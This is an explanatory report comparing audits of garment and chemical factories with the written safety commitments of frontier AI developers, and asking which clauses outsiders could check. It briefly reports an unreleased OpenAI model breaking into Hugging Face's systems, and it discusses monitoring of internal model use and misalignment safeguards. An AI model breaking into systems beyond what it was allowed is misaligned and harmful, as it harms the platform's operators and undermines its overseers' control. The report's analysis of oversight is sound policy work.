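The Fair Labor Association, of which Nike is a founding member, later investigated after a university representative complained. Its investigator interviewed 102 current workers, 100 of them at the factory, and found no serious or systemic threat of coercion. The association then revised its summary to say that parts of the factory's conduct broke its standards. Nike eventually offered workers twice the compensation the association had recommended, though less than the WRC had calculated.

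In *FLA Responds to Misleading Allegations by the Clean Clothes Campaign* (2025), the association argued that Covid restrictions had left the original report incomplete, particularly by limiting contact with workers and preventing access to factory records, and called its own investigation more robust. Factory records and more interviews are useful evidence, but workers who had seen a colleague flee the country may not have spoken freely inside the factory.

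At the Hulu Garment factory in Cambodia, managers gave workers a sheet with a payslip attached, and the workers marked it with a thumbprint, believing they were acknowledging their pay. The text underneath said they were resigning, which would cost them their severance pay. More than 300 protested the next day. Cambodia's Arbitration Council ruled against them, but the WRC found that the factory had dismissed them illegally and calculated that it owed 456 workers about $1.1 million.

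Amazon, one of Hulu's customers, hired the consultancy Impactt for a second opinion. Impactt acknowledged that workers could not have given informed consent, but it calculated a lower severance figure than the WRC did, based on its reading of when the workers' current contracts began. Partners for Dignity & Rights disputes that reading and says the second opinion gave Amazon a reason to treat a clear case as complicated.

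The third case concerns V.K. Garment, a Thai factory that supplied Tesco. According to Just Style, Burmese migrants who worked there between 2017 and 2020 allege that they earned £4 a day and worked seven days a week. They have sued Tesco and its auditor, Intertek, in London for negligence and unjust enrichment. Partners for Dignity & Rights also accuses Intertek of writing up one audit in three different ways. The case was still before the court when the group published its report in June 2025.

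*Thailand auditing industry fails to protect migrant workers*, a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, notes that Nike, Intertek's Thai office and LRQA, which now owns ELEVATE, did not respond to Radio Free Asia's requests for comment on the Thai cases.

### The Bangladesh Accord

In May 2013, after Rana Plaza collapsed, brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which took most of these powers away from individual companies. Short and colleagues describe the Accord as a legally binding commitment to fund hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of safety improvements, and say the brands agreed to it because of intense pressure on their reputations. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the programme covered about 1,600 factories.

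Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on a steering committee, with a neutral chair from the ILO. The committee appointed a chief safety inspector, who could not also work for a brand, union or factory. The committee could not interfere with inspections or the publication of reports without clear evidence of incompetence or misconduct.

| Power | Ordinary social audit | Gujarat experiment | Bangladesh Accord |
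|---|---|---|---|
| Selects the auditor | Brand or factory | Random draw | Committee of brands and unions |
| Pays | Brand or factory | Central fund | Brands jointly, in proportion to their purchases |
| Sets the scope | The client or its audit programme | The state's audit scheme | The agreement |
| Can dismiss | The client, by hiring another firm | The regulator, by withdrawing certification | The committee, on limited grounds |
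| Decides on publication | The client, which rarely publishes | Nobody publishes, but the regulator gets the report | The programme, which publishes reports and repair plans |
| Acts on findings | The brand, if it chooses | The regulator | Factories and brands, under the contract |

The agreement required factories to make the repairs that inspectors ordered. Brands had to agree on commercial terms that made the repairs affordable, and to stop buying from factories that refused to cooperate. Unions could take a brand that neglected these duties to binding arbitration. They did this twice in 2016, and both brands settled, one of them for $2.3 million.

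The first round of inspections, at about 1,100 factories, identified more than 80,000 hazards. By 2018 the programme reported that about 85 per cent of those hazards had been fixed. These figures are the programme's own, but it published the reports and repair plans for each factory, so workers and journalists could check them against the buildings.

It is harder to tell how much of this progress came from the contract with the unions. Nobody assigned factories to the Accord at random, and the government and the ILO were also working on safety at the time. North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety without unions as parties to the contract, and it too reported that its factories had completed more than 90 per cent of repairs by 2018. Both programmes used specialist engineers, covered a narrow set of dangers and followed up on repairs,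 which may explain much of the progress. The arbitration cases suggest that the stronger argument for a binding contract with unions is its effect when a brand loses interest.

Factory owners complained that they had to pay for repairs while buyers kept demanding low prices. Many repairs also ran far past their deadlines. The programme did not inspect wages or hours, and it did not cover factories that sold only to other brands. Its safety coverage also had gaps, as the boiler explosion at Multifabs showed.

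In 2020 a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections in Bangladesh. Owners of the inspected factories sit on its board alongside brands and unions, so they now share powers that the Accord had kept from them. Brands and unions signed a successor agreement, the International Accord, in 2021 and have since extended the programme to Pakistan.

### Which changes have measured effects

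The Gujarat package has the strongest evidence, because researchers assigned it at random and measured both honesty and pollution. Anyone copying only one part, such as the central fund, cannot assume the same result.

Training auditors, rotating them and including women on teams are all associated with more recorded violations. These changes are cheap, and Short and colleagues found that managers at several auditing firms did not consider such factors when they put teams together. But the study does not show that the changes made workers better off. Having the buyer pay for the audit is also associated with more recorded violations, again without evidence that workers benefited. Surprise visits, which critics of auditing often recommend, yielded only slightly more violations than announced ones, and the difference could have been due to chance.

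Stronger legal liability for audit firms, limits on using audits as a legal defence, and compulsory publication of social audits are still recommendations without measured effects. An expert at one audit firm told Human Rights Watch that compulsory publication would make firms like his check their work more carefully. The closest evidence on publication comes from the Indian state of Maharashtra, which publishes star ratings of how much large plants pollute. According to J-PAL, pilot results suggest that a plant with a public rating is more likely to receive a legally actionable notice from the regulator, but this does not show whether the plants then pollute less.

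## What AI companies have committed to in writing

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because the state had limited how much dust a chimney could emit, and a second engineer could measure the same chimney. Frontier AI developers have made many written promises since 2023, but few of them include a limit that a second person could check by measurement.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test new models before release, to report publicly on what the models can and cannot do, and to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that anyone who has them can use to run the model. Releasing a new model with no outside testing would break the commitment, but the text set no minimum, so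 a company could arguably comply by hiring one expert for an afternoon.

Ten months later, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments, 16 companies made more specific promises. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how the company would keep risks below those thresholds. In the extreme, a company that could not do so promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

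Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework on time. It was much harder to check whether the thresholds were sensible, since each company chose its own. AI developers wrote their frameworks separately, whereas Canada's chemical firms had written their detailed codes together. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of the twelve developers that had written one by then.

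### The frameworks in force

Anthropic published its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. The latest edition (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Five of the policy's nine versions date from 2026, and the most important change came in a complete rewrite that February. The 2025 policy allowed Anthropic to deploy or keep a model only if the model was far enough below the dangerous thresholds or the company had already put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the stricter set, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

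OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023 and had a major revision in April 2025. It rates a model "High" if the model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented new ones. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. An unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a different model, Astra, was approaching the Critical level for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at Critical under the existing framework, the first OpenAI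 model to reach that level.

Google DeepMind has had a Frontier Safety Framework, based on "critical capability levels", since May 2024. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google revised the framework in September 2026. The revision added tracked tiers below the critical levels for weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It also raised the security level for three kinds of dangerous capability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the next month, assesses Gemini 4 Argon against both the critical and the tracked levels for weapons.

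### Six kinds of clause

The frameworks use different terms but share most of their parts. The table rates one clause of each kind from Anthropic's policy, which is the most detailed about its own procedures, on the first two of the four questions. The ratings are a judgement.

| Kind of clause | Example | Is a breach defined? | Does evidence of a breach exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI does the research | Partly | Partly, because it depends on an estimate of progress without AI |
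| Evaluation | Risk Reports describe the tests and their results | Yes for reporting, no for the choice of tests | Yes, in test records |
| Safeguard | Filters at least as robust as the company's first set | Yes, if the same test applies to both | Yes, if Anthropic keeps the old filters or their results |
| Pause | Delay while Anthropic has a significant lead | No | Little, beyond what managers believed |
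| Governance | At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report | Yes | Yes, in distribution records |
| Disclosure | A Risk Report every three to six months | Yes | Yes, in publication dates |

**Capability thresholds.** Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most mathematical clause in the policy. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient. The effective scale of their models then grows by

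g = 3 × 3 = 9 times a year.

Anthropic defines "double the rate of progress" as two normal years' progress in one year. At a normal gain of 9 times a year, that means a gain of 81 times, not 18. The baseline is whichever is faster: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, or the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling.

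Anthropic can measure its own computing power and efficiency, but nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without AI. The company revised its definition of the threshold in April and again in July 2026, when it decided that the threshold would not be met if progress held steady only because AI was making up for a slowdown elsewhere. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

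*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents from November 2026. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety report that accompanies the model), dated 9 November, the company concluded that the model did not meet the threshold. In a securities filing the next day, it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the filing concerns the company's rate of progress rather than a single model. The policy allows for this by counting progress that Anthropic will "observe or expect". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), outside evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.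 Even with a detailed definition, two competent checkers could still disagree by months about when the company met the threshold it announced in November.

Showing that a model has reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is easier than showing that it hasn't. In OpenAI's summary, a model at this level can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Logs of a model doing this in a test are good evidence that it has crossed the threshold, but a model may also fail the test because the evaluators gave it poor tools or instructions. "Many" and "well-protected" are also open to argument, though less so once a model has broken into a long list of systems.

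**Evaluations.** Anthropic's early policy set many numerical requirements. For example, the company had to test its models every three months and devote a set share of computing power to drawing out their full abilities. It removed several of these figures in October 2024, and it now writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It promises to publish the tests it chose and their results, so an auditor could find that Anthropic had left out a result, but not that it had used the wrong test.

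Anthropic promises filters to stop people with basic training from making weapons, and says these will be "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the automated screens it first used to block dangerous requests. This sets a minimum that an auditor could check by running the same attacks against the old and new versions. The recommendations for the industry set no such minimum. They ask developers to make "a strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and experts may disagree about whether an argument is strong.

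A less conspicuous clause could give auditors more to check. Anthropic promises that after it describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it will either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy changes. Auditors can then check Anthropic against the description, which can be far more specific than the policy. But Anthropic decides which changes are noteworthy, and it can weaken a safeguard without breaking the promise if it reports the change. Under a separate clause, Anthropic only "should make a strong attempt" to stop lasting changes from significantly raising the risk.

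**Pauses.** Anthropic has committed to delaying development or deployment in two situations. The first is when it has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and its own protections are worse. If a competitor is close behind and careless, neither commitment applies, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported the change as a decision not to stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. That is roughly right about what Anthropic is obliged to do, but it can still choose to stop.

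OpenAI's 2025 edition had a blunter rule for models at Critical. The company had to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. An outsider with the training logs could check whether development had halted, but OpenAI writes the standard, so it decides how long the halt lasts. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, including its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results.

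Governance and disclosure clauses are the easiest to audit. Anthropic must keep a named officer in charge of the policy, give its board quarterly updates on reports of non-compliance, and commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it followed its main procedures. That review covers procedure and not "substantive outcomes", so it resembles the Responsible Care audits of management systems. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so the company decides what its own vague clauses mean.

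The policy's most clearly checkable commitment is "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months," which outsiders can verify from publication dates alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in August, so the next one is due by the end of February 2027.

The promise of outside review is less firm. Anthropic must have a Risk Report reviewed externally if the report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted, but its own officers and overseers decide whether each condition holds. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold for automated research, but the duty to get a review depends on whether a particular model has crossed it. A reader cannot tell from the policy whether the announcement triggered the duty. METR reviewed part of the August report anyway, so the ambiguity has had little effect so far.

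### Rewriting a pause clause

Anthropic's commitment to pause while in the lead would be its most burdensome to keep, but outsiders can't check it. The company says it will delay its work "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." An auditor would have to find out what managers believed and decide how large a lead is significant. Even with access to every email, she could find a breach only if managers had written that they were well ahead and the company had carried on regardless.

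An auditable version might read as follows. The figures are invented, and the public index would have to be named and the annex written in advance.

> If Anthropic or its external reviewer finds that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, the board will record within seven days which competitors have released a model within five points of it on the index named in Annex 1. If none have, Anthropic will not release the model or begin training a larger one until the reviewer confirms in writing that the safeguards in Annex 2 have passed the tests listed there. Anthropic may resume earlier only if a competitor comes within five points. It will publish the date it stops and the date it resumes, each within 14 days.

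An auditor could check this version against board minutes, training logs and the index, and someone other than Anthropic could start the countdown. But the index would count only models already released, whereas Anthropic's original wording takes account of rivals who will soon develop a comparable model. Anthropic would therefore have to stop even if a rival were a week from overtaking it. Anthropic might reasonably refuse those terms, but it could then propose a different limit.

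Annex 2 is the harder part to write because it calls for the company to specify tests for a model that does not exist yet. Anthropic has argued since 2024 that it cannot do this well.

### The SaferAI scores

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, made the most detailed comparison of the frameworks. They scored 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the process. They published each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons, so readers can dispute individual marks.

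Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company adopting the highest-scoring existing practice on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

SaferAI adapted its criteria from its own researchers' framework, which was based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Different criteria or weights would give different scores. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were or whether companies kept them. They also say that low marks may be natural in such a young field. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing companies than for measuring how far each falls short of 100 per cent.

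The assessment found that most of the 12 companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps, including pausing development, and often left unclear who would make the final decision. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance.

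Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors. OpenAI's 2025 revision, for instance, allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could let standards fall across the industry, since each company could point to another's lapse. They would also be hard to audit, because the criterion would depend on what competitors did, and much of the evidence would be in the competitors' files.

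The study also found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific in later editions, without a clear justification. When a company publishes neither a change log nor an explanation, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it loosened a rule for good reasons or simply backed down.

The study describes the frameworks as of late 2025, and the three companies above have changed theirs since. Anthropic's 34 per cent was for a policy it replaced in February 2026. The new policy might do better on governance and transparency, because it adds Risk Reports and lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, approve reviewers and request reviews. It would probably do worse on pausing. Anthropic logs its changes with short explanations, which answers one complaint, but the study's criticism of rules tied to competitors now applies to it more strongly. Google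 has added its new tiers, and OpenAI has begun its rewrite.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* lists the executives as Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and the heads of Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

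The companies promised four layers of control. The first is "robust internal controls" that monitor what models can do, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems in unintended ways. The second is an internal team that checks those controls. For the third, each company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work as intended. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure any problems get fixed.

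On paper, this commitment goes further than the earlier ones because it makes outside auditing a general duty. The National Law Review notes that the signatories did not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means, how to test, what the auditor must report or whether anyone will publish the results.

Outsiders can still check parts of the accord, such as whether a company has an independent board committee and an external auditor. But these promises have no deadline, so a company with no auditor a year after signing could claim to be looking for one.

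The auditor must decide whether controls "are operating as intended", and the company itself decides what is intended. If a company intends its monitoring to review one conversation in a thousand, and it does, the auditor can truthfully report success. This would be a proper audit under ISO's definition if the company had written its controls down in detail, but it would not show that the controls were any good. Two companies with protections of very different strength could both pass, just as chemical plants with very different targets could obtain the same certificate.

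If a company has only general aims for its controls, the IAASB's rules would bar an accountant from accepting the work as an assurance engagement. Evaluators who are not accountants may have no such rule. Their work could still be useful, but readers should treat the result as an expert opinion, not as a finding that the company met a standard.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the flexibility and calls the industry's responsibilities explicit and clear. It also asks which agency or document would determine whether controls are "robust". Until someone answers that, the responsibilities are clear only in general terms. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that it might make sense to write the steps into law. If they publish common criteria, the accord could become auditable without changing its text.

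### Why developers want flexible wording

Anthropic gives the fullest account of why it moved away from precise rules. Its first reason is that the science is immature, so specific methods go out of date, fixed tests may miss new dangers, and a list of controls for future models is "overly rigid". Its own experience partly supports this. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four shortfalls, which remain on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. In another area, the tests were not designed to establish a promised safety margin, which was meant to allow a sixfold increase in scale before a model reached a threshold. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance.

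The two shortfalls call for different remedies. Nobody could predict the sixfold margin with confidence, so it was reasonable to replace a rule that required evidence nobody had. The deadline was an ordinary rule, and Anthropic missed it narrowly. The company clarified the wording and extended the interval to six months, which left a date that anyone could check. A rule that proves too strict can often be loosened in this way without becoming vague. Missing the deadline also did the company very little harm, which weakens the case that precise promises are dangerous.

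SaferAI's scores give another reason to doubt that immature science explains most of the vagueness. Banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, so AI companies could have copied these practices. If missing knowledge were the main obstacle, the frameworks should score much higher on governance than on the analysis of new dangers. The best practices scored 75 per cent on governance and 39 per cent on risk analysis and evaluation, but the median company scored only 20 per cent on governance and 17 per cent on risk analysis and evaluation. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

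The second reason is competition. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This is a serious argument against an unconditional promise to stop, but it does not justify vague conditions, since "if no rival is within five points" is as conditional as "if we have a significant lead". Anthropic's better answer is its admission that it will often not know which situation applies, because its rivals' unreleased models are secret. A shared index or an evaluator who works with several companies could supply some of that information.

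Anthropic's policy suggests that third parties should decide which safety arguments are adequate for all frontier developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require testing, auditing and evaluators embedded in the companies. Anthropic has already volunteered to accept such evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's.

A third reason is that companies set bolder goals when missing them is not a breach. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it describes as not "hard commitments", provides some support. One goal, recorded in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build an internal method for finding ways around its filters against chemical and biological weapons that matched or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic set the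 goal in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027, expressed only "moderate confidence", and announced on 6 October that it had succeeded. The test of whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" leaves room for judgement, but the deadline, comparison and promised report make this non-binding goal easier to audit than the company's commitment to pause.

The Roadmap is therefore a reason to let companies miss their goals, but not to let them leave those goals vague. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the February rewrite, defended aspirational goals by arguing that the earlier strategy of making specific commitments had been a mistake. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and that withdrawing them made future trust harder even if the promises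 were unwise. In a second post, Mowshowitz called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", partly because Anthropic can change it at any time.

That last objection applies to precise clauses as well. Anthropic's board can approve a new version after consulting the Trust, and the company need only publish it on or before the day it takes effect. Anthropic could therefore extend the deadline for a Risk Report the day before missing it, and an auditor would find no breach. The change would appear in the log, which helps prevent the company from weakening its rules unnoticed. A notice period of, say, 90 days before any weaker rule took effect would be a better protection, and it would require no advances in the science of testing AI models.

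## What outsiders can check from public information

Public information usually shows whether an AI developer published a document it promised. It gives some evidence of whether the developer followed the procedure it promised, mostly when the company describes its own conduct, and it rarely settles whether the developer's judgement was sound. For example, anyone who visits Anthropic's website in March 2027 will be able to see whether the company met the deadline for its next Risk Report. It is much harder to find out whether the company ran the tests the report describes, and harder still to tell whether it was right to call a risk low. People who accuse a developer of breaking its safety framework often fail to separate these three questions.

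### Who published a framework

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 agreed to show how they had kept them "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks", according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They also promised to explain publicly any later change of approach. If a signatory has published nothing, outsiders can tell that it has broken its promise, whatever precautions it takes in private.

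Nine days after the deadline of 10 February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit watchdog, announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It concluded that most of the 16 signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. Meta had published a framework, which appears in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, so The Midas Project presumably objected to its contents. Graders may disagree about whether a framework's thresholds are specific enough to count.

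By late 2025 the number of signatories had grown to 20. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had published no framework. That leaves 12 that had. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had "published or announced" a framework. That count could include companies that had only announced one, so the two counts may not cover the same companies.

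Z.ai, formerly Zhipu and one of the three Chinese signatories, still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Alibaba and DeepSeek had none either, but they never signed the Seoul commitments, so only Z.ai had broken a promise.

### Late and missing model reports

Developers also publish a system card, or model card, for each major new model. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI said it would continue to publish its safety findings "with each frontier model release". A day earlier, it had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and explained that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public that March, describing the first version as experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later.

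Nobody disputed the dates, but people disagreed about whether GPT-4.1 was a "frontier" model and whether an experimental version counted as a release, and the companies decided both questions themselves.

Companies also withhold facts that would help others challenge such decisions. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on a group of indicators that includes a model's size and architecture. Without knowing a model's size, readers can't easily dispute a company's claim that it is too minor to need a report. Companies could avoid most of this argument by promising to publish a report on the day any new model goes on sale.

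### Grading the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to grade companies' conduct. The SaferAI scores grade only the wording of frameworks. The paper covers all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024 and breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models. Two of the researchers scored every company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation each time. They used only material that the companies had published by the end of 2024.

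Working from the same documents, the two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 yes-or-no scores, or 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They blamed much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77, while Apple scored 13. The companies that signed first generally did better, perhaps because their practices were already closer to the commitments.

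The researchers scored an indicator as zero if they found no adequate public evidence for it. They acknowledge that a company might be keeping a promise without publishing anything about it, and that only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A zero is therefore stronger evidence of a breach for some commitments than for others. Only five companies got the point for reporting their safety evaluations. The companies had promised these reports, so a zero there is good evidence of a breach. Most companies also scored zero on protecting model weights, but a company may have excellent security and good reasons not to describe it.

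The study gives two averages for model-weight security, 17 per cent in its abstract and 23 per cent in its results. The difference comes from Palantir, which is listed in the text among 11 companies that scored zero but has full marks in the detailed table. Either way, most companies had published almost nothing on the subject.

The scoring was also sometimes generous. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that produce either, and these companies mostly received the points anyway. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. Half of the companies got the point for outside testing, but the score does not show how much testing they commissioned.

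The 53 per cent average is therefore closer to a measure of how much companies had shown the public than of how many promises they had kept. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, such as a progress report published after six months. They praise a page on which Anthropic lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken.

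### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies more broadly. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected public material up to 3 June on nine companies and 37 indicators. It also sent the companies a survey on matters they tend not to publish, such as protections for whistleblowers. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. These are the Future of Life Institute's overall grades, with two of the six areas:

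| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

A survey can fill some gaps in public information, which is an advantage over the White House study, but a company can decline to answer or give a flattering reply. Where gaps remain, the reviewers use their own judgement. For example, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all lacked a published framework, but Z.ai and Alibaba received a D- for safety frameworks and DeepSeek received an F. The institute says the ratings of all three largely reflect Chinese regulation. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot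 see how much the seven reviewers disagreed.

The grades also combine publication, conduct and the reviewers' judgement, so a C for Google DeepMind might reflect a missing document, a weak procedure or the reviewers' doubts about its whole approach to safety. The reviewers are well qualified, but several have long argued that the industry is moving too fast. One of them, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel publicly disputed OpenAI's account of a 2026 release.

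Some of the index's findings depend less on the reviewers' opinions. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) leads with this finding. Anyone with the old editions of the companies' frameworks can check the finding by comparing them with the new ones, though the comparison does not show whether a company would have honored its old pledge.

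### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a new coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had treated as High for cybersecurity at launch, a precaution it took because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Within days the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore a new California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026) reported the complaint and OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

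The complaint was based on a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that describes the danger at each rating and lists the safeguards OpenAI requires. For a High rating in cybersecurity, the list includes safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI had given the model that rating but, according to the Midas Project, did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied that the framework required the safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which is roughly the ability to carry out a long series of steps, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning. It based the autonomy condition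 on the words "in conjunction with", but those words appear in the framework's column on dangers, not its column on safeguards.

| Passage in the framework | What it provides | Whose reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, safeguards column | Safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy | The Midas Project's |
| Cybersecurity, dangers column | A model that can get around OpenAI's controls is dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
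| Separate entry on long-range autonomy | A possible response, if such a model is also rated High in any area, is to require a report on misalignment safeguards | The Midas Project's, weakly |

The Midas Project has the stronger argument about the text. A reader would look for OpenAI's obligations in the safeguards column, which has no condition about autonomy. The separate entry already deals with models that have both abilities, so on OpenAI's reading the cybersecurity requirement would add little. But drafters do repeat themselves, and it is reasonable to interpret a safeguard by the danger listed beside it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the online forum LessWrong about the 2025 edition, gave the same reading as the Midas Project but added the word "probably", so at least one outsider saw room for doubt. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, saw none and accused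 OpenAI of claiming ambiguity rather than admitting that it had not followed its plan.

If the Midas Project's reading is right, most of the evidence against OpenAI came from OpenAI itself. OpenAI wrote in its system card that it had monitored internal use of its models for five months, but only asynchronously, which could not prevent harm in the way a report on internal safeguards would require. It is less clear whether internal use was "large-scale", though OpenAI said its monitoring covered all internal use of Codex through its standard tools, which suggests that it was. The Midas Project would have had a weaker case if OpenAI had written nothing about its monitoring, so a company that discloses less can be harder to accuse.

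If OpenAI's reading is right, settling the dispute requires a judgement about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted it had no robust test for this. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not prove that the new model lacked the ability.

The outside test results in the system card are mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. Both had access to the model before its release, and the public knows their results through OpenAI's summary.

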